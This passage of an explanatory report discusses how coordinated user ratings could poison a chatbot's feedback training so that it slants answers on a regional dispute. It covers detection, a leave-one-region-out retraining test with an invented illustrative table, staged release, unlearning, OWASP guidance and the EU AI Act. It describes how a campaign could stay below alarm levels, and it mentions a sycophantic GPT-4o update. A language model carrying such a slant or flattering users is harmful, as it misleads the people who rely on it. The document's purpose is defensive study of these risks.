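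A slow campaign could also keep each update below the alarm level. If each monthly update added two points, eight updates would add 16. The company should therefore also compare each new version with one from at least a year earlier.

The largest gap in release tests is the choice of questions. OpenAI had no release test for flattery even though its staff had discussed the risk, and a company is less likely to know that it should test for a slanted account of a dispute between two villages in a country where it has no office. Even a test that covers the dispute could miss the problem if it is written in neutral language, because the model may have learned to give the slanted account only to people who write like the campaigners.

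### How many languages do companies test?

Companies test general knowledge in many more languages than they use for some safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results from a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic tested whether the model refused harmful single requests and answered harmless ones in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

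Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on the 42-language test, up from 93.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. A drop of 20 percentage points in one language would have lowered the average by less than half a point, and small gains in other languages could have offset it. A poisoning campaign might not lower the score at all, since a model can answer factual questions correctly and still favour one side of a dispute.

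Anthropic's results also show why companies need to test the product people use. Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of single harmful requests safely without a system prompt, and 99.53% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. A system prompt that told a chatbot to present both sides of a dispute could similarly hide a slant from testers, and the slant would reappear in other companies' products built on the same model.

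### Reviewers who didn't supply the ratings

People who read the language have to judge the answers, but they shouldn't be the same people who rated them. The company could recruit translators, teachers and journalists, including some from minorities and from across the border. Reviewers shouldn't know which answers came from the new version, so that they can't approve or oppose the update regardless of the answers.

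Reviewing 200 answers from each version on one dispute would take about 13 hours at two minutes per answer. Covering 20 disputes in each of 50 languages would take about 13,000 hours for every update. A large company could do that a few times a year, but not every five hours, which is how often Cursor can update its coding agent. The company could have a language model sort the answers first and then ask people to check a sample, although automatic judges are least reliable in the small languages where the company would most need them.

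Reviewers can also share the slant. If nearly everyone who reads the language learned the same version of history at school, they may see nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it. Reviewers from the other country would be more likely to object, but they might also object to a fair answer. The company would learn that the two groups disagree but would still have to decide what the chatbot should do.

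### Training without one region's ratings

A more direct test is to train the update again without the suspect region's ratings and compare the results. NIST describes a similar, older method for protecting spam filters, which checks each training example and leaves out any that lowers the filter's accuracy. Testing ratings one at a time would be too slow for a large language model, and the effect of each would usually be too small to measure, but a company could leave out a whole region's ratings at once.

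The table shows what a campaign might look like in such a test. The figures are invented.

| Version of the model | Slanted answers in Estonian | Slanted answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 10% |
| Update with all ratings | 30% | 12% |
| Update without the Estonian ratings | 12% | 11% |
| Update without the same number of ratings chosen at random | 29% | 12% |

Here the slant in Estonian grew by 20 points, and the Estonian ratings account for 18 of them. The last row is a control, which shows that removing just any ratings wouldn't have had the same effect.

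The result wouldn't show whether the raters were campaigners or ordinary Estonians with a strong opinion. The company also couldn't just release the version trained without them, because it would lose their honest feedback on grammar and everything else. But it would know which raters to look at, and it could then investigate their accounts or leave out only their ratings on the dispute.

The test is also expensive, because covering 50 regions would take 50 extra training runs for each update. A company could save money by running it only in regions where answers to the fixed questions had already changed, or by using a smaller model, though smaller models don't always respond to poison the same way.

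The test can also miss a campaign run from accounts registered in another country or written in another language. It would understate the effect of a slow campaign, because if the slant had built up over seven earlier updates, leaving out the latest month's ratings would remove only that month's effect. To measure the full effect, the company would have to go back to the version from before the campaign and leave out all eight months of ratings.

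### Releasing slowly and undoing the damage

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. OpenAI finished releasing its overly flattering GPT-4o update within two days and realised its mistake two days later. If it had paused at 10% for a week, most users would never have seen that version.

That worked out fairly quickly because flattery is easy to notice and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. In a language where only 50 honest ratings concern the dispute, releasing the update to 1% of users first might produce no honest complaints. The company could hold the update back in that language until reviewers approved it, but its speakers would then wait longer for improvements.

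Companies would also need to repeat these checks for every update, not just for new products. NIST's examples of real poisoning include Gmail and Tay, although much of what Tay posted was repetition. Attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to mislead its spam filter into letting their malicious messages through. They were relying on Google to keep updating the filter after its release.

Restoring the previous version removes a bad update quickly, but the campaign's ratings would still be in the company's data and could poison the next update. To remove them, the company needs a record of which ratings went into which update and which account each rating came from. NIST describes "poison forensics", which starts after someone has noticed an attack and traces it back to the training examples that caused it.

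The company could then retrain from a saved version that predates the attack, which is a form of exact unlearning. If a campaign began in March and was discovered in September, the company would go back to February's version and repeat the later updates without the campaign's ratings. Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to cancel the influence of particular examples, takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees that the influence is gone.

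Even retraining removes only the ratings the company has identified. The company would also have to remove any slanted answers it had reused as training data. Such reuse is one reason ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI removed the original cause.

### Guidance from OWASP

NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks for software developers, both offer voluntary guidance. NIST warns that attackers can poison RLHF because companies may deliberately collect its data from large numbers of people. Much of the advice in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* would apply to user ratings, though the document doesn't mention them. OWASP advises developers to record where data came from, keep each version of a dataset, look for anomalies and test models with simulated attacks.

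OWASP also suggests storing information from users in a separate database that the model can consult, so that developers can change that information without retraining the model. This would suit typed corrections, since developers could delete a false one immediately. It wouldn't work for a thumbs-up, which contains no information for the model to look up.

OWASP published a new version of its list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, SC Media reported. The security company Invicti says the category now includes attempts to subvert fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Companies use ratings at this stage.

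### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rule on poisoning, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies only to "high-risk" AI systems and so doesn't cover most chatbots. High-risk systems include ones used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A general chatbot that answers a question about a border wouldn't normally qualify, but one that a school used to mark exams might. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

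Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. A slanted chatbot could create one if the company trained its next version on the slanted answers. However, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) groups feedback loops with natural causes of changes in data, such as a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine, and discusses deliberate attacks separately.

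The article's cybersecurity rules fit a ratings campaign better. They require measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. But they also refer to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and the company invites real users to click the thumbs-up button. Regulators or courts might have to decide whether 200 users who coordinate their ratings count as attackers.

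The EU's rules for high-risk AI, including Article 15, don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

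High-risk systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and routine retraining on users' ratings might not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
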